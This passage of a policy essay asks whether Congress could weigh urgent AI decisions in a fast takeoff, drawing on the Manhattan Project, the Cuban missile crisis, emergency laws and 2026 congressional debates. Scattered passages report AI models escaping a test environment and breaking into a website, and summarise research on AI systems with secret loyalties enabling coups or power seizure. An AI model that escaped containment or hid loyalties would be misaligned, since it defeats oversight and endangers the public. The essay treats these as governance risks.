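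Congress still had to provide the money. In February 1944 Stimson, Marshall and Bush told House Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin about the bomb. Four senators learned of it that June. Congress then had 531 members, and *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024) also puts the number who knew at seven. The leaders got the funds into larger appropriations bills and told colleagues that the money was for the war and should not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. That year Congress authorized $800 million for the bomb without realising it, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

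Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, told Stimson in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the project's money came from funds for the Army Corps of Engineers and from a budget called "Expediting Production". He and Marshall had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in closed, off-the-record sessions. In February 1945 he told another subcommittee that the project had already cost $1.2 billion and refused to answer several further questions, and its members raised no objection.

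Some members of Congress were less patient. The project employed 120,000 people, and members were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. Albert Engel, a congressman on the military appropriations subcommittee, had wanted to inspect the project in 1944, but Patterson talked him out of it. In February 1945 Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson met Engel and two colleagues and told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He then advised Stimson to give Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he believed would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

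Harry Truman, as a senator, led a committee that investigated war spending, and the War Department also refused to let it visit the project's site at Pasco, Washington. Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman became vice president in January 1945 but learned about the bomb only after Roosevelt's death made him president in April.

On 25 April, Stimson and Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, briefed Truman for 45 minutes. Groves had written a memo that assumed the bomb would be used. "The target is and was always expected to be Japan," it read, and the first part of a specially trained air unit was about to leave for its overseas base. In July, Groves drafted the order to drop the bombs, and Stimson and Marshall approved it. Some historians conclude that Truman inherited the decision more than he made it, though Knight-Boyle stresses that he could have stopped the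 bombings and chose not to.

Truman had more than three months before Hiroshima, but he had few choices, mainly because the Manhattan Project had spent years preparing for one outcome before anyone told him about it. A president who took office shortly before an AI project was ready to automate its research could be in a similar position. The staff would have a plan and a schedule, and refusing would mean stopping work that was well underway.

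There was a good case for keeping the bomb secret from the public, because American officials feared that Germany was building one too and an open debate might have helped it. But the administration could have given a small committee of legislators the full facts in private, and it did eventually tell seven members some of them. Patterson himself suggested in February 1945 that two senators and two representatives visit the main sites. Germany's surrender in May removed the original reason for the race, but the administration did not use the remaining months to bring Congress in. Congress did not create a permanent oversight committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, until 1946.

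An informed Congress might well have approved everything. Most Americans told pollsters that August that they supported the bombings. But Congress held no debate beforehand, so we cannot know what it would have decided if informed, or what conditions it might have set.

### Thirteen days in 1962

On the morning of 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that a US spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He called together about a dozen advisers, who became known as ExComm. The group included the secretaries of state, defence and the treasury, the director of the CIA, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, but no member of Congress.

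The group met in secret for most of a week. On the first day much of the discussion was about bombing the missile sites, and Kennedy expected to order at least a limited strike. By the weekend he had settled on a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to back down. Kennedy met congressional leaders on 22 October, about two hours before he announced the blockade on television. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October.

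The change of mind during the first week supports Robert Kennedy's view that a 24-hour deadline would have been much riskier, because a decision on the first day would probably have been to launch an air strike. The extra days helped even though only the executive deliberated, so better deliberation does not always require more people.

The meeting with congressional leaders also complicates the assumption that including Congress makes decisions safer. Two senior senators, Richard Russell and William Fulbright, argued for invading Cuba. But they had just heard the news, and several of the President's advisers had also favoured force at first. Kennedy did not tell congressional leaders earlier because he wanted to choose a response before the Soviet Union knew he had found the missiles. The missiles' progress towards readiness limited how long he could take, but keeping Congress out for the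 first six days was his own decision. He could have asked a few senators to join his advisers, at the risk of a leak.

### How well the comparison holds

Most of the AI decisions would have deadlines closer to Kennedy's than to the ten minutes for a nuclear launch decision. In the August case, the rival is six weeks behind, which is more than three times the length of the missile crisis. That is little time to pass an ordinary bill, but enough for closed hearings and for the two-week emergency statute discussed earlier. Loss of control comes closest to the ten-minute deadline, but staff can reverse the quickest response to it. A false alarm at an AI project might delay work by a few days, whereas a false alarm during the Cold War, when the United States had several, could have started a nuclear war.

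The comparison with Kennedy is less reassuring when there are many decisions in a row. His advisers dealt with one crisis that ended after thirteen days. A fast takeoff could bring a new decision every few weeks, perhaps for a year or more, with each deadline shorter than the last. Officials who handled the first decision carefully could be exhausted by the fifth, and Congress cannot hold emergency hearings all the time.

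Nuclear planners also set up ways to check that a threat was real. US early warning compares data from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radar. An estimate that a rival's AI project is six weeks behind would rest on weaker evidence. Analysts might have to infer it from chip purchases, intercepted messages and published research, and a rival could hide or exaggerate its progress. The President would be relying on a deadline that could easily be wrong by months.

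AI development most resembles the Manhattan Project in its secrecy, but private ownership changes the parallel. In the 1940s, Engel and his colleagues could ask questions because the project needed public money. AI companies pay for their research with revenue and investment, so Congress has no appropriation to delay. However, these companies sell their systems to the public and have to tell investors about their risks. The warning about faster AI progress in Anthropic's share-sale filing gave legislators more notice than most of them had about the bomb in 1944.

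A government takeover could remove much of that openness. Officials could classify the research and stop selling the newest systems, and they might be able to direct the companies' chips under existing law without asking for much new money. The workers would also be harder to notice. The Manhattan Project needed whole towns of workers, and rumours reached Congress partly through people who lived near the sites. A project that made its gains through better software might employ a few thousand people in ordinary offices.

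Private companies are also handing research to AI systems gradually, so there is no single decision for Congress to vote on. The share of research that Anthropic's systems do largely on their own has risen without any official having to approve it. If the administration needed new money or legal powers for a government takeover, Congress could at least ask for terms.

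## How legislatures have acted under time pressure

Premise 3 is that legislatures and publics could not weigh urgent decisions in time. Congress has passed several major laws within days of a crisis, but this is only weak evidence against the premise, because a legislature can vote on a text that few of its members have read.

### Four emergency laws

The table gives dates and final votes for the 2001 authorization of military force, the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act, the 2008 bank rescue, and the CARES Act, the main economic response to COVID-19.

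| Law | First draft | Final Senate vote | Final House vote | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization of force | 12 September 2001 | 98–0, 14 September | 420–1, 14 September | 18 September |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 19 September 2001 | 98–1, 25 October | 357–66, 24 October | 26 October |
| Bank rescue | 20 September 2008 | 74–25, 1 October | 263–171, 3 October | 3 October |
| CARES Act | 19 March 2020 | 96–0, 25 March | No recorded vote, 27 March | 27 March |

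The White House sent congressional leaders a draft authorization the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Grimmett (2006), in *Authorization For Use Of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks*, explains that the leaders negotiated the wording themselves and bypassed the committees. The draft would have let the President use force against those behind the attacks and also "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". Key legislators strongly opposed this second power, and the final text covers only those whom the President determines to have had a part in the attacks or to have harboured those who did. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that minutes before the vote the administration also asked for authority to use force inside the United States, and that he refused. The official record of the debate does not mention this request.

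Other members had much less time. Senators discussed the final text in party meetings that ended at 10.15 on the Friday morning, and they had passed it by eleven. They agreed to hold no more votes until the following Wednesday, so any change by the House would have delayed the law for days. Jane Harman, then a representative, remembered five hours of debate in the House and less in the Senate, according to Diplomatic Courier's *AUMF reasserting the role of Congress* (2013). The House rejected a motion to make the President report to Congress every 60 days.

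A few leaders therefore deliberated for two days about one important clause and improved it. Even they did not foresee how presidents would use the final text. Senator Dick Durbin, who voted for the resolution, said in 2013 that few if any senators had thought they were voting for the longest war in American history, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress rethinks 9/11 law on military force*. The Bush administration also cited the resolution as authority for wiretapping Americans without warrants, though Daschle insists in *Congress didn't give Bush right to spy* that the subject never came up in the negotiations.

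The PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, took Congress five weeks, but members gained little from the extra time. The Justice Department wrote the first draft. On 3 October the House Judiciary Committee spent six hours on its own version, voted on amendments and approved it 36–0, according to *Patriot Bill Moves Along* (McCullagh, 2001). The new wiretapping powers in that version would have expired after two years.

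The House never voted on the earlier bill. McCullagh (2001), in *Update on anti-terror bill*, reported on 12 October that the House would instead vote on the text the Senate had passed the night before, with five or six changes. The surveillance powers would now last until the end of 2006. A member complained in the Congressional Record (2001) that the Rules Committee, which decides how bills reach the floor, had met at eight that morning. Under the terms in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 107-238* (2001), members had an hour for debate and could not offer amendments. The House passed the new text that afternoon.

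Congressional leaders introduced the final version of the USA PATRIOT Act on 23 October 2001, and the President signed it three days later. Sunlight Foundation's *Congress Had No Time to Read the USA PATRIOT Act* (2009) concludes that the public could not see the final version beforehand and that members of Congress barely could. In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked details of government surveillance, James Sensenbrenner, who had sponsored the Act in the House, said that Congress had never meant to allow the mass collection of Americans' phone records.

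Lack of time cannot fully explain why Congress gave the executive more power in the Patriot Act. Congress had set 16 of the Act's most controversial provisions to expire in 2005, which gave it a chance to reconsider them without the rush. Farrier (2007), in *The Patriot Act's Institutional Story*, finds that the second round was far more complex than the first but gave the executive even more power.

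The bank rescue is the best evidence against premise 3. With large financial firms failing, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets. His draft was about three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. Committees questioned him within days, and congressional leaders negotiated a much longer bill that released the money in stages, restored some court review, limited executives' pay and created oversight bodies. On 29 September the House rejected the bill, 228 to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 778 points. The Senate added tax breaks and higher deposit insurance, and the House passed the new version four days after its first vote.

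Members of the House had heard the administration's case and their constituents' complaints, and they felt able to refuse. But the tax breaks were probably meant more to win votes than to improve the rescue. Members who voted yes also got something different from what Paulson had described. Within two weeks the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks, and in November Paulson dropped the plan to buy mortgage assets. The law defined what he could buy so broadly that he did not have to ask Congress again.

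Senate Republicans wrote the first draft of the CARES Act, then negotiated with Democrats and the Treasury. Democrats blocked the bill twice, partly because it gave the Treasury a $500 billion fund with few conditions. The final version created a special inspector general and a congressional commission to oversee the fund, and it barred the fund from lending to businesses that the president or members of Congress controlled. But the bill was hundreds of pages long. In April, Congress's own tax analysts estimated that more than four-fifths of the benefit from the bill's change to the tax treatment of business losses would go to people with incomes above $1 million. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had voted for the Act, requested the estimate and then tried to repeal the change.

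In each of these cases a few leaders bargained hard, while most members could only vote yes or no. The leaders did best when the text was short. The central grant of power in the 2001 authorization is about 60 words long, and they noticed within two days that one clause went too far, but nobody could check the whole PATRIOT Act that quickly.

By that standard, Congress could probably have a useful two-week debate about whether an AI system should take over research at a government project. The question is short, but the information needed to answer it is difficult. Members would have to rely on the project's staff to tell them how likely the system was to deceive its makers, much as they relied on Paulson in 2008.

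The emergency laws also had advantages that an AI decision might lack. Everyone could see the attacks, the bank failures and the pandemic, but Congress might not know about a secret AI project. Each law also gave the president powers or money he wanted, so a veto was unlikely. The laws are therefore poor evidence that Congress could quickly forbid something a president wanted to do.

### Parliaments during COVID-19

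The COVID-19 pandemic put nearly every legislature under pressure at once and made it dangerous for members to meet. Many legislatures met less often, either by video or with fewer members in the room.

Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, which is over 300 pages long, between 19 and 25 March 2020, and the House of Commons dealt with all its stages in one day. Ministers agreed to let members vote every six months on keeping the temporary powers. But the government imposed England's first lockdown under a public health law from 1984. The rules took effect on 26 March, and the Commons did not vote on them until 4 May, more than five weeks later.

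New Zealand's Parliament stopped sitting for about a month during the 2020 Covid-19 lockdown. In its place, a committee with an opposition majority, chaired by the leader of the opposition, questioned ministers publicly by video. The committee could embarrass the government but not amend the lockdown rules. Hungary's parliament voted 137–53 on 30 March 2020 to let the government rule by decree with no end date, and it ended the arrangement in June.

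Spain's response to Covid-19 in 2020 is the closest parallel to a series of urgent AI decisions. The government could declare a state of alarm for 15 days but needed the lower house to approve any extension, and members voted on six extensions that spring. In October they approved a single six-month extension, which the Constitutional Court later ruled unconstitutional. Spain's parliament was able to make an urgent decision about every two weeks for about three months. The long extension suggests that it did not want to keep voting that often, though the government also preferred fewer votes.

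In *Should I Stay (Open) or Should I Close?* (2022), Waismel-Manor, Bar-Siman-Tov and colleagues compared legislatures in 159 countries during the first wave of COVID-19. They found no relation between how severe the pandemic was in a country and how far its legislature cut back its work. Legislatures in weak democracies were at greater risk of being sidelined. If the same is true of a fast takeoff, a legislature's prior strength might matter more than the size of the emergency.

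### Slow lawmaking on AI

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member governments agreed on a text in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Its first bans applied in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, the same period would bring more than forty years' worth of progress at the current rate.

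The delay did help in one respect. The Commission's draft had no rules aimed at general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, but lawmakers were still working on the text and could add some. If AI had been advancing ten times faster, they might have faced several such surprises before they finished.

The US Congress has spent about as long on the most powerful AI systems without passing a general law on their safety. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Senators held nine closed forums on AI that autumn and published a "roadmap" the following May, and a House task force reported in December 2024. CBS News' *Democrats, Republicans in stalemate over potential AI regulation* stated in September 2026 that no federal law regulates AI, though a 2025 law does require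 online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones.

Congress came under much more pressure that September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), several current employees publicly agreed with him, and dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down. OpenAI had also disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

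The House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI, and a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Johnson argued that the country would lose the race to China if Congress "races in" with an emergency session, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported.

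Members already had several bills to consider. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the main ones:

- Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted developers of the largest models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Their bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control.
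- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a mandatory "kill switch" and a power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns.
- Senate majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were still working on a bill that they had not published.

Senator Bernie Sanders, meanwhile, wanted to ban superintelligence altogether. None of the proposals had enough support to pass.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) attributes the result mainly to the cost of living and perceived corruption, so the vote had little to do with AI. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings and demands for documents early in 2027. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan has drafted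 a bill that would make developers liable for some harms their systems cause. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

Democrats have not settled on an AI bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) reports no clear consensus on which core ideas could become law. Legislators had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI.

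### What held Congress back

Procedure was part of the problem. Many committees share responsibility for AI and rarely act together, as eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) points out, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A single committee or a reserved place on the calendar would help. But congressional leaders bypassed the committees in 2001 because they wanted a law. The Speaker did not want one in September 2026, so new procedures would have made little difference unless they could force a vote against his wishes.

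Congress also lacked information. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, wanted every senator to have a secret briefing on how frontier models are tested, whether China can get advanced chips, and how AI might help attackers damage American infrastructure, according to eNCA. One senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that it would be "a waste" for staff to learn a lot about AI when a special committee could do it for them. Regular briefings and expert staff would help, but they take time to build up, so Congress would need them before a takeoff began. They may not have produced a law in 2026, because members who had followed AI closely for years also disagreed about what to do.

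That disagreement was sincere. Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought it would make the United States lose its lead over China. Moran, who co-sponsored the kill-switch bill, still wanted AI to "flourish" and called for prudent policymaking. Democrats differ among themselves over licensing, liability and taxes on AI companies. Faster procedures would only make legislators confront these disagreements sooner. Legislators settle such differences by bargaining and voting, and they can do some of this in advance by agreeing on how they would respond to a particular danger.

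The likely veto may matter most from January. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" in September and promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto", though he said he would probably make deals at some point. Murray and Miranda's *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises* reported that Democrats had won 237 House seats by the afternoon after the election. They had at least 54 Senate seats, and The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* reported that two more races were undecided. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about fifty Republicans in the House and at least eleven in the Senate.

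Members of Congress could attach AI rules to a bill that the President needs, such as the annual defence or spending bills, as National Law Review suggests. Public opinion might also sway him or enough Republicans. Neither method is fast, and the big annual bills come on a fixed schedule.

In the August case, Congress could more easily allow a president to hand research to AI systems than stop him. He might get a resolution allowing it within two weeks, as President Bush got his authorization for military force in 2001. To stop him by law, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto, however fast it worked.

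### When inaction is a choice

One reply is that Congress did make a decision, which was to leave frontier AI alone. Johnson and Trump were elected, they had heard the warnings, and they gave their reasons in public. Trump claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Johnson also had a point about haste, given what happened with the PATRIOT Act. If democratic deliberation means weighing reasons before deciding, it can lead to the conclusion that no new law is needed.

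The absence of a rule is most clearly a legislature's choice when its members have voted on the question. In July 2025, for example, the Senate heard objections to a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, then voted 99–1 to remove it.

The safety bills of September 2026 are different because the House took no such vote on them. When a speaker keeps a bill off the floor, members cannot vote on it, and nobody can tell whether a majority would have supported it. In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and in an October survey 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation. Polls are no substitute for deliberation, and people who want more regulation may disagree about which kind, but these results make it harder to claim that Congress's inaction reflected what the public had decided.

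Inaction is also easier to defend when a later Congress can revisit it. The new majorities can take up the same bills in January, and until then the companies continue under the rules they had in September. In the August case, any objections from members returning from recess would come after the fact.

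## Why decisions would pass to a few executive officials

If Congress is in recess or cannot agree, someone will still make the urgent decisions. Premise 4 is that a few executive officials would. They can act before anyone else, they control the classified information, and a permanent security staff prepares their choices. Congress has also already given them broad powers by law. All of this was true before AI, so there is a record to judge the premise by.

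### Acting first and alone

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that Congress and the courts can do little to restrain a modern president through law. Legislators and judges react to events. In a crisis they usually know less than the executive, and they fear blame if they get in its way. Posner and Vermeule think that elections and public opinion still restrain presidents, and do so better than statutes, and that a wealthy, educated population protects democracy.

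The 2011 air war in Libya fits the first half of this argument. Glennon (2014) notes in *National Security and Double Government* that President Obama joined the attack without the approval of Congress, although the United States faced no actual or imminent threat. When members of Congress complained that June, about three months into the bombing, the White House replied that the American role fell short of full-blown hostilities.

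Glennon, who teaches international law at Tufts University, disputes the second half. He doubts voters know enough to restrain anyone, and he cites a 2006 survey in which 88 percent of Americans aged 18 to 24 could not find Afghanistan on a map of Asia. This seems a little unfair, since voters can punish a president for a war without knowing where it is, as long as they can see that it is going badly. In the August case, the new system would design its successor inside a few data centres, and for weeks there might be nothing for outsiders to see.

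### Secrecy

The executive largely decides who may see classified information, so members of Congress often depend on the administration for the facts they would need to oppose it. Glennon gives two examples from the Obama years. In 2010 the White House threatened to veto an intelligence bill that would have required it to tell more legislators about covert operations. In 2013, a week after the President promised more transparency, it refused to give Congress full access to the legal opinions that justified its targeted killings.

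In August, a member of Congress who doubted that the rival was six weeks behind would have to ask the administration for the evidence. The administration might show it to a few congressional leaders if they agreed to keep it secret. Those leaders could object in private, but they could hardly rally their colleagues against a plan they weren't allowed to describe.

Glennon writes that "big groups keep big secrets poorly," and cites a Washington Post count of 46 federal departments and agencies doing classified security work, with almost 2,000 private companies helping them. An AI project could be easier to keep secret because it might need far fewer people, and fewer still once AI systems took over most of the research.

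### Powers that Congress has already granted

Presidents often don't need to claim new powers, because old laws already grant them so many. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, gives the example of Franklin Roosevelt, who closed every bank in the country in March 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a law from the First World War. By his count, more than 40 national emergencies were still in force in October 2025. In June 2026, the administration used export controls in an order against two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

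Congress has itself given much of its power to the executive. Legislators tend to write emergency powers broadly because they cannot predict the next emergency, and a later president can then apply those powers to situations that nobody had in mind.

Courts usually accept a president's claim that there is an emergency. Rozenshtein's examples run from the Civil War to the travel bans of President Trump's first term. The best-known exception is the *Youngstown* case of 1952, in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. But no law authorized that seizure. A president who directed AI companies under the Defense Production Act could at least argue that the law authorized it, so the companies would find it harder to win in court.

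### Staff who frame the options

Glennon's main claim is that elected presidents don't decide much about national security either. He borrows an idea from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist, who wrote that Britain had a "double government" in which the monarchy and the House of Lords impressed the public while the House of Commons and the cabinet governed. In Glennon's American version, the public looks to the president, Congress and the courts, but several hundred senior officials in the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies make most of the key security decisions. He thinks these officials are openly responding to the incentives of their jobs, not plotting.

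Decisions could pass to a few officials partly because the president has to rely on career staff to tell him what is going on and what he could do about it. In 2004 the Defense Department and related agencies had 668,000 civilian employees, and only 247 of them were political appointees. Truman, who set up the National Security Council, worried that presidents would find it hard to ignore its recommendations, even though they were only advice.

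The staff also learn which advice is welcome. Glennon tells how McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, once pointed out to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, as friendly counsel, that Galbraith always advised against using force. An official who heard the same thing might save his objections for the cases he cared about most, and the president would hear fewer of them.

Glennon's main evidence is that Obama kept most of President Bush's security policies after campaigning against them, and that many of the same officials served both men. There are simpler explanations. Obama chose which officials to keep, and he may have changed his mind about the policies after he read the intelligence and knew voters would blame him for the next attack. He also ended torture, so he could overrule the security agencies on something that mattered to him. Kennedy likewise decided against the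 air strike that several of his advisers had first favoured.

A president can do this for only a few decisions at a time, though, and only if he knows enough to notice what his staff have left out. In August, the staff would probably give the President a memo with three or four options. One would be to refuse the handover, with an estimate of how much that would shrink the lead. The memo might not mention calling Congress back for closed hearings unless somebody on the staff wanted them.

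### What AI would add

Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could strengthen the presidency. He thinks today's systems, or those of the next few years, would be enough for all five, so his argument does not depend on a fast takeoff.

He starts with emergency powers. Past emergencies were rare and eventually ended, but AI could help hostile states attack so often that the emergency became permanent. In his example, a foreign adversary attacks the power grid, and the president orders AI systems to monitor all network traffic. The crisis is over in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues.

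Enforcing laws completely would also shift decisions to executive officials. Prosecutors and agencies now choose which offences to pursue because they cannot pursue them all. An AI system could identify every person who had overstayed a visa, and the president could say he was only carrying out the laws Congress had passed. But Congress wrote many of those laws expecting officials to overlook minor cases.

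Rozenshtein's third mechanism is propaganda. The First Amendment does not limit how much the government may say, and AI would let a president send a different message to every citizen at almost no cost. People might then never hear about a congressional investigation, or hear only that it threatened them.

National security would become harder to oversee because official secrecy would surround AI systems that even their designers cannot fully explain. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this a "double black box". Rozenshtein imagines a foreign military's AI system probing the electrical grid at 3.47 one morning. An American system detects it within 30 milliseconds, classifies this as preparation for an attack, and disables the other side's air defences and communications. An officer learns of the operation at 3.51, the president at 7.30, and leaders in Congress later that day from a CNN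 report.

Premise 4 does not quite fit this example, because no official makes the decision. The people who wrote the system's instructions made it, perhaps months earlier. They may have been few and unelected, but they had plenty of time, and Congress could have debated the instructions before anyone switched the system on.

AI could give presidents real control of the executive branch. Truman joked that Eisenhower would give orders as president and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein suggests that a government could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check whether every memo and agenda agrees with his views. A president now has time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues, but the model could apply his predicted views to issues he has never considered, such as wetlands permits.

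If this worked, the officials in Glennon's account would lose much of their influence to the president, or to whoever trained the model. Glennon and Rozenshtein therefore expect different people within the executive to gain influence, though neither expects Congress to. Rozenshtein's evidence is still thin. In his one real case, Trump's Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation, a much narrower task than running the government.

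In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, Rozenshtein and several other legal scholars ask what would happen if AI agents took over the work of civil servants and soldiers. People can refuse an unlawful order. The law protects them from dismissal if they do, a later administration might prosecute them if they don't, and they have consciences. They also leak information. The public learned about the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the National Security Agency's surveillance because insiders spoke up. AI agents would by default have no such motives, and the government would design them to keep its secrets. The scholars suspect that officials might therefore give AI agents their most controversial work.

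In *AI 2027*, Congress acts only after a leak. But once AI systems did the research and wrote the memos, fewer people would be able to leak them, and those people might understand less of what they read.

Automation might not go this smoothly. Governments adopt software slowly and clumsily, as scholars writing in Lawfare acknowledge, and an executive branch that took years to adopt AI would get little help from it during a takeoff lasting months. The systems might also disobey. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in 2026, but a system that disobeyed for its own reasons would be no substitute for a civil servant with a conscience. Designers could instead build systems that refuse unlawful orders or report abuses to Congress, which would help if Congress could check what the executive had installed.

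### From control to a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how control over AI could let someone seize power. Until now, anyone who wanted to overthrow a government has needed a lot of help, especially from soldiers. With advanced AI, a head of government could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to him. The leader of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty that testers missed, and wait for the armed forces to adopt them. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for strategy, weapons design and hacking until nobody could stop them.

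Decisions could pass to a few officials without any dramatic event. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that an intelligence explosion inside a company could let power build up undetected and disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. They add that many of the same concerns would remain if a government took over the company.

A coup of this kind would need much more than a lead in AI research. Somebody would have to build the robots or get the armed forces to rely on the systems, and that could take years even if the software improved in weeks. A group that relied on hacking and strategy could move sooner, though it would still have to get people to obey it afterwards. The possibility of a coup matters most for premise 5, because officials who made the August decision alone would normally have to answer for it later, but not if nobody could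 remove them.

### What crisis simulations found

Nobody has lived through a fast takeoff, so researchers have asked people to act one out. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often advises the US government, has done this most often. Girven, who works on the exercises, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play across all participants.

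*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads a discussion. Intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it calls AGI, and asks the government for direct support. The participants discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend a course of action to the President.

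Participants disagreed mostly about how much it would matter if China reached AGI first. Those who thought the first country to do so would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant "short-circuiting" the government's usual processes. Others worried more about the danger to humanity and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI.

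This supports premise 4 in one respect. Officials may skip normal procedure because they believe there is no time, and in this exercise that belief depended partly on a definition. However, the exercises are not evidence that executive officials would be the ones to decide, because RAND chose that in advance by designing them to simulate the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security.

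RAND gave participants the same roles in very different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, that also simulated a Principals Committee. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

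CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two House committees played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. But the legislators had to do the executive's job. Defense One (2026), reporting on a lawmakers' war game that month, lists choices such as which networks to defend first and whether moving American forces would deter China. We would learn more about premise 3 from a game about passing a law in two weeks.

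The tabletop version of *AI 2027* compresses time even more. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, Adler describes playing the AI system in a game where each 30-minute round represented a few months. Dice rolls set the AI's goals, and he notes that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Short rounds also favour players who can decide on their own, because half an hour is too short for a hearing, although Congress could hold several in the months that a round represents.

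Girven says RAND's purpose is to prepare for a crisis, not to predict one. The exercises serve that purpose well enough. An exercise to test premise 4 would need players for Congress, the courts, the states and the press, with moves that could succeed.

### Whether companies would decide instead

The main alternative to premise 4 is that company executives would make the decisions. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* lists among the government's challenges that the technology is "not being developed by government". The Washington Times (2025) quotes Jim Mitre of RAND asking what the government would do if a company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million of the best programmers at the touch of a button.

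An AI company might not announce that it was handing its research over to AI. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them, and some systems might never be released. The most valuable use may be to automate the company's own research, and a company that did this could extend its lead by keeping it secret. If so, the handover would be complete before the President was briefed on it. Anthropic is already gradually handing its research over to AI.

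Companies would probably find it harder to keep control later. They need electricity, chips and protection from foreign spies, and the government can help with all three. In RAND's scenario, the company asks the government for support. The government can also give orders that a company has to obey, as Anthropic found in June. Company executives would plausibly make the early decisions, because only they would know there was anything to decide, and officials would take over once the systems looked important enough to national security.

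That sequence could fail if a company became too powerful to command. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think AGI could give the state so much capacity for surveillance and control that citizens could no longer restrain it, or strengthen private groups so much that the state lost its authority. They do not try to settle which is more likely. A company that depended on the state's chips and power lines would threaten the state less than many groups that each had a copy of the system.

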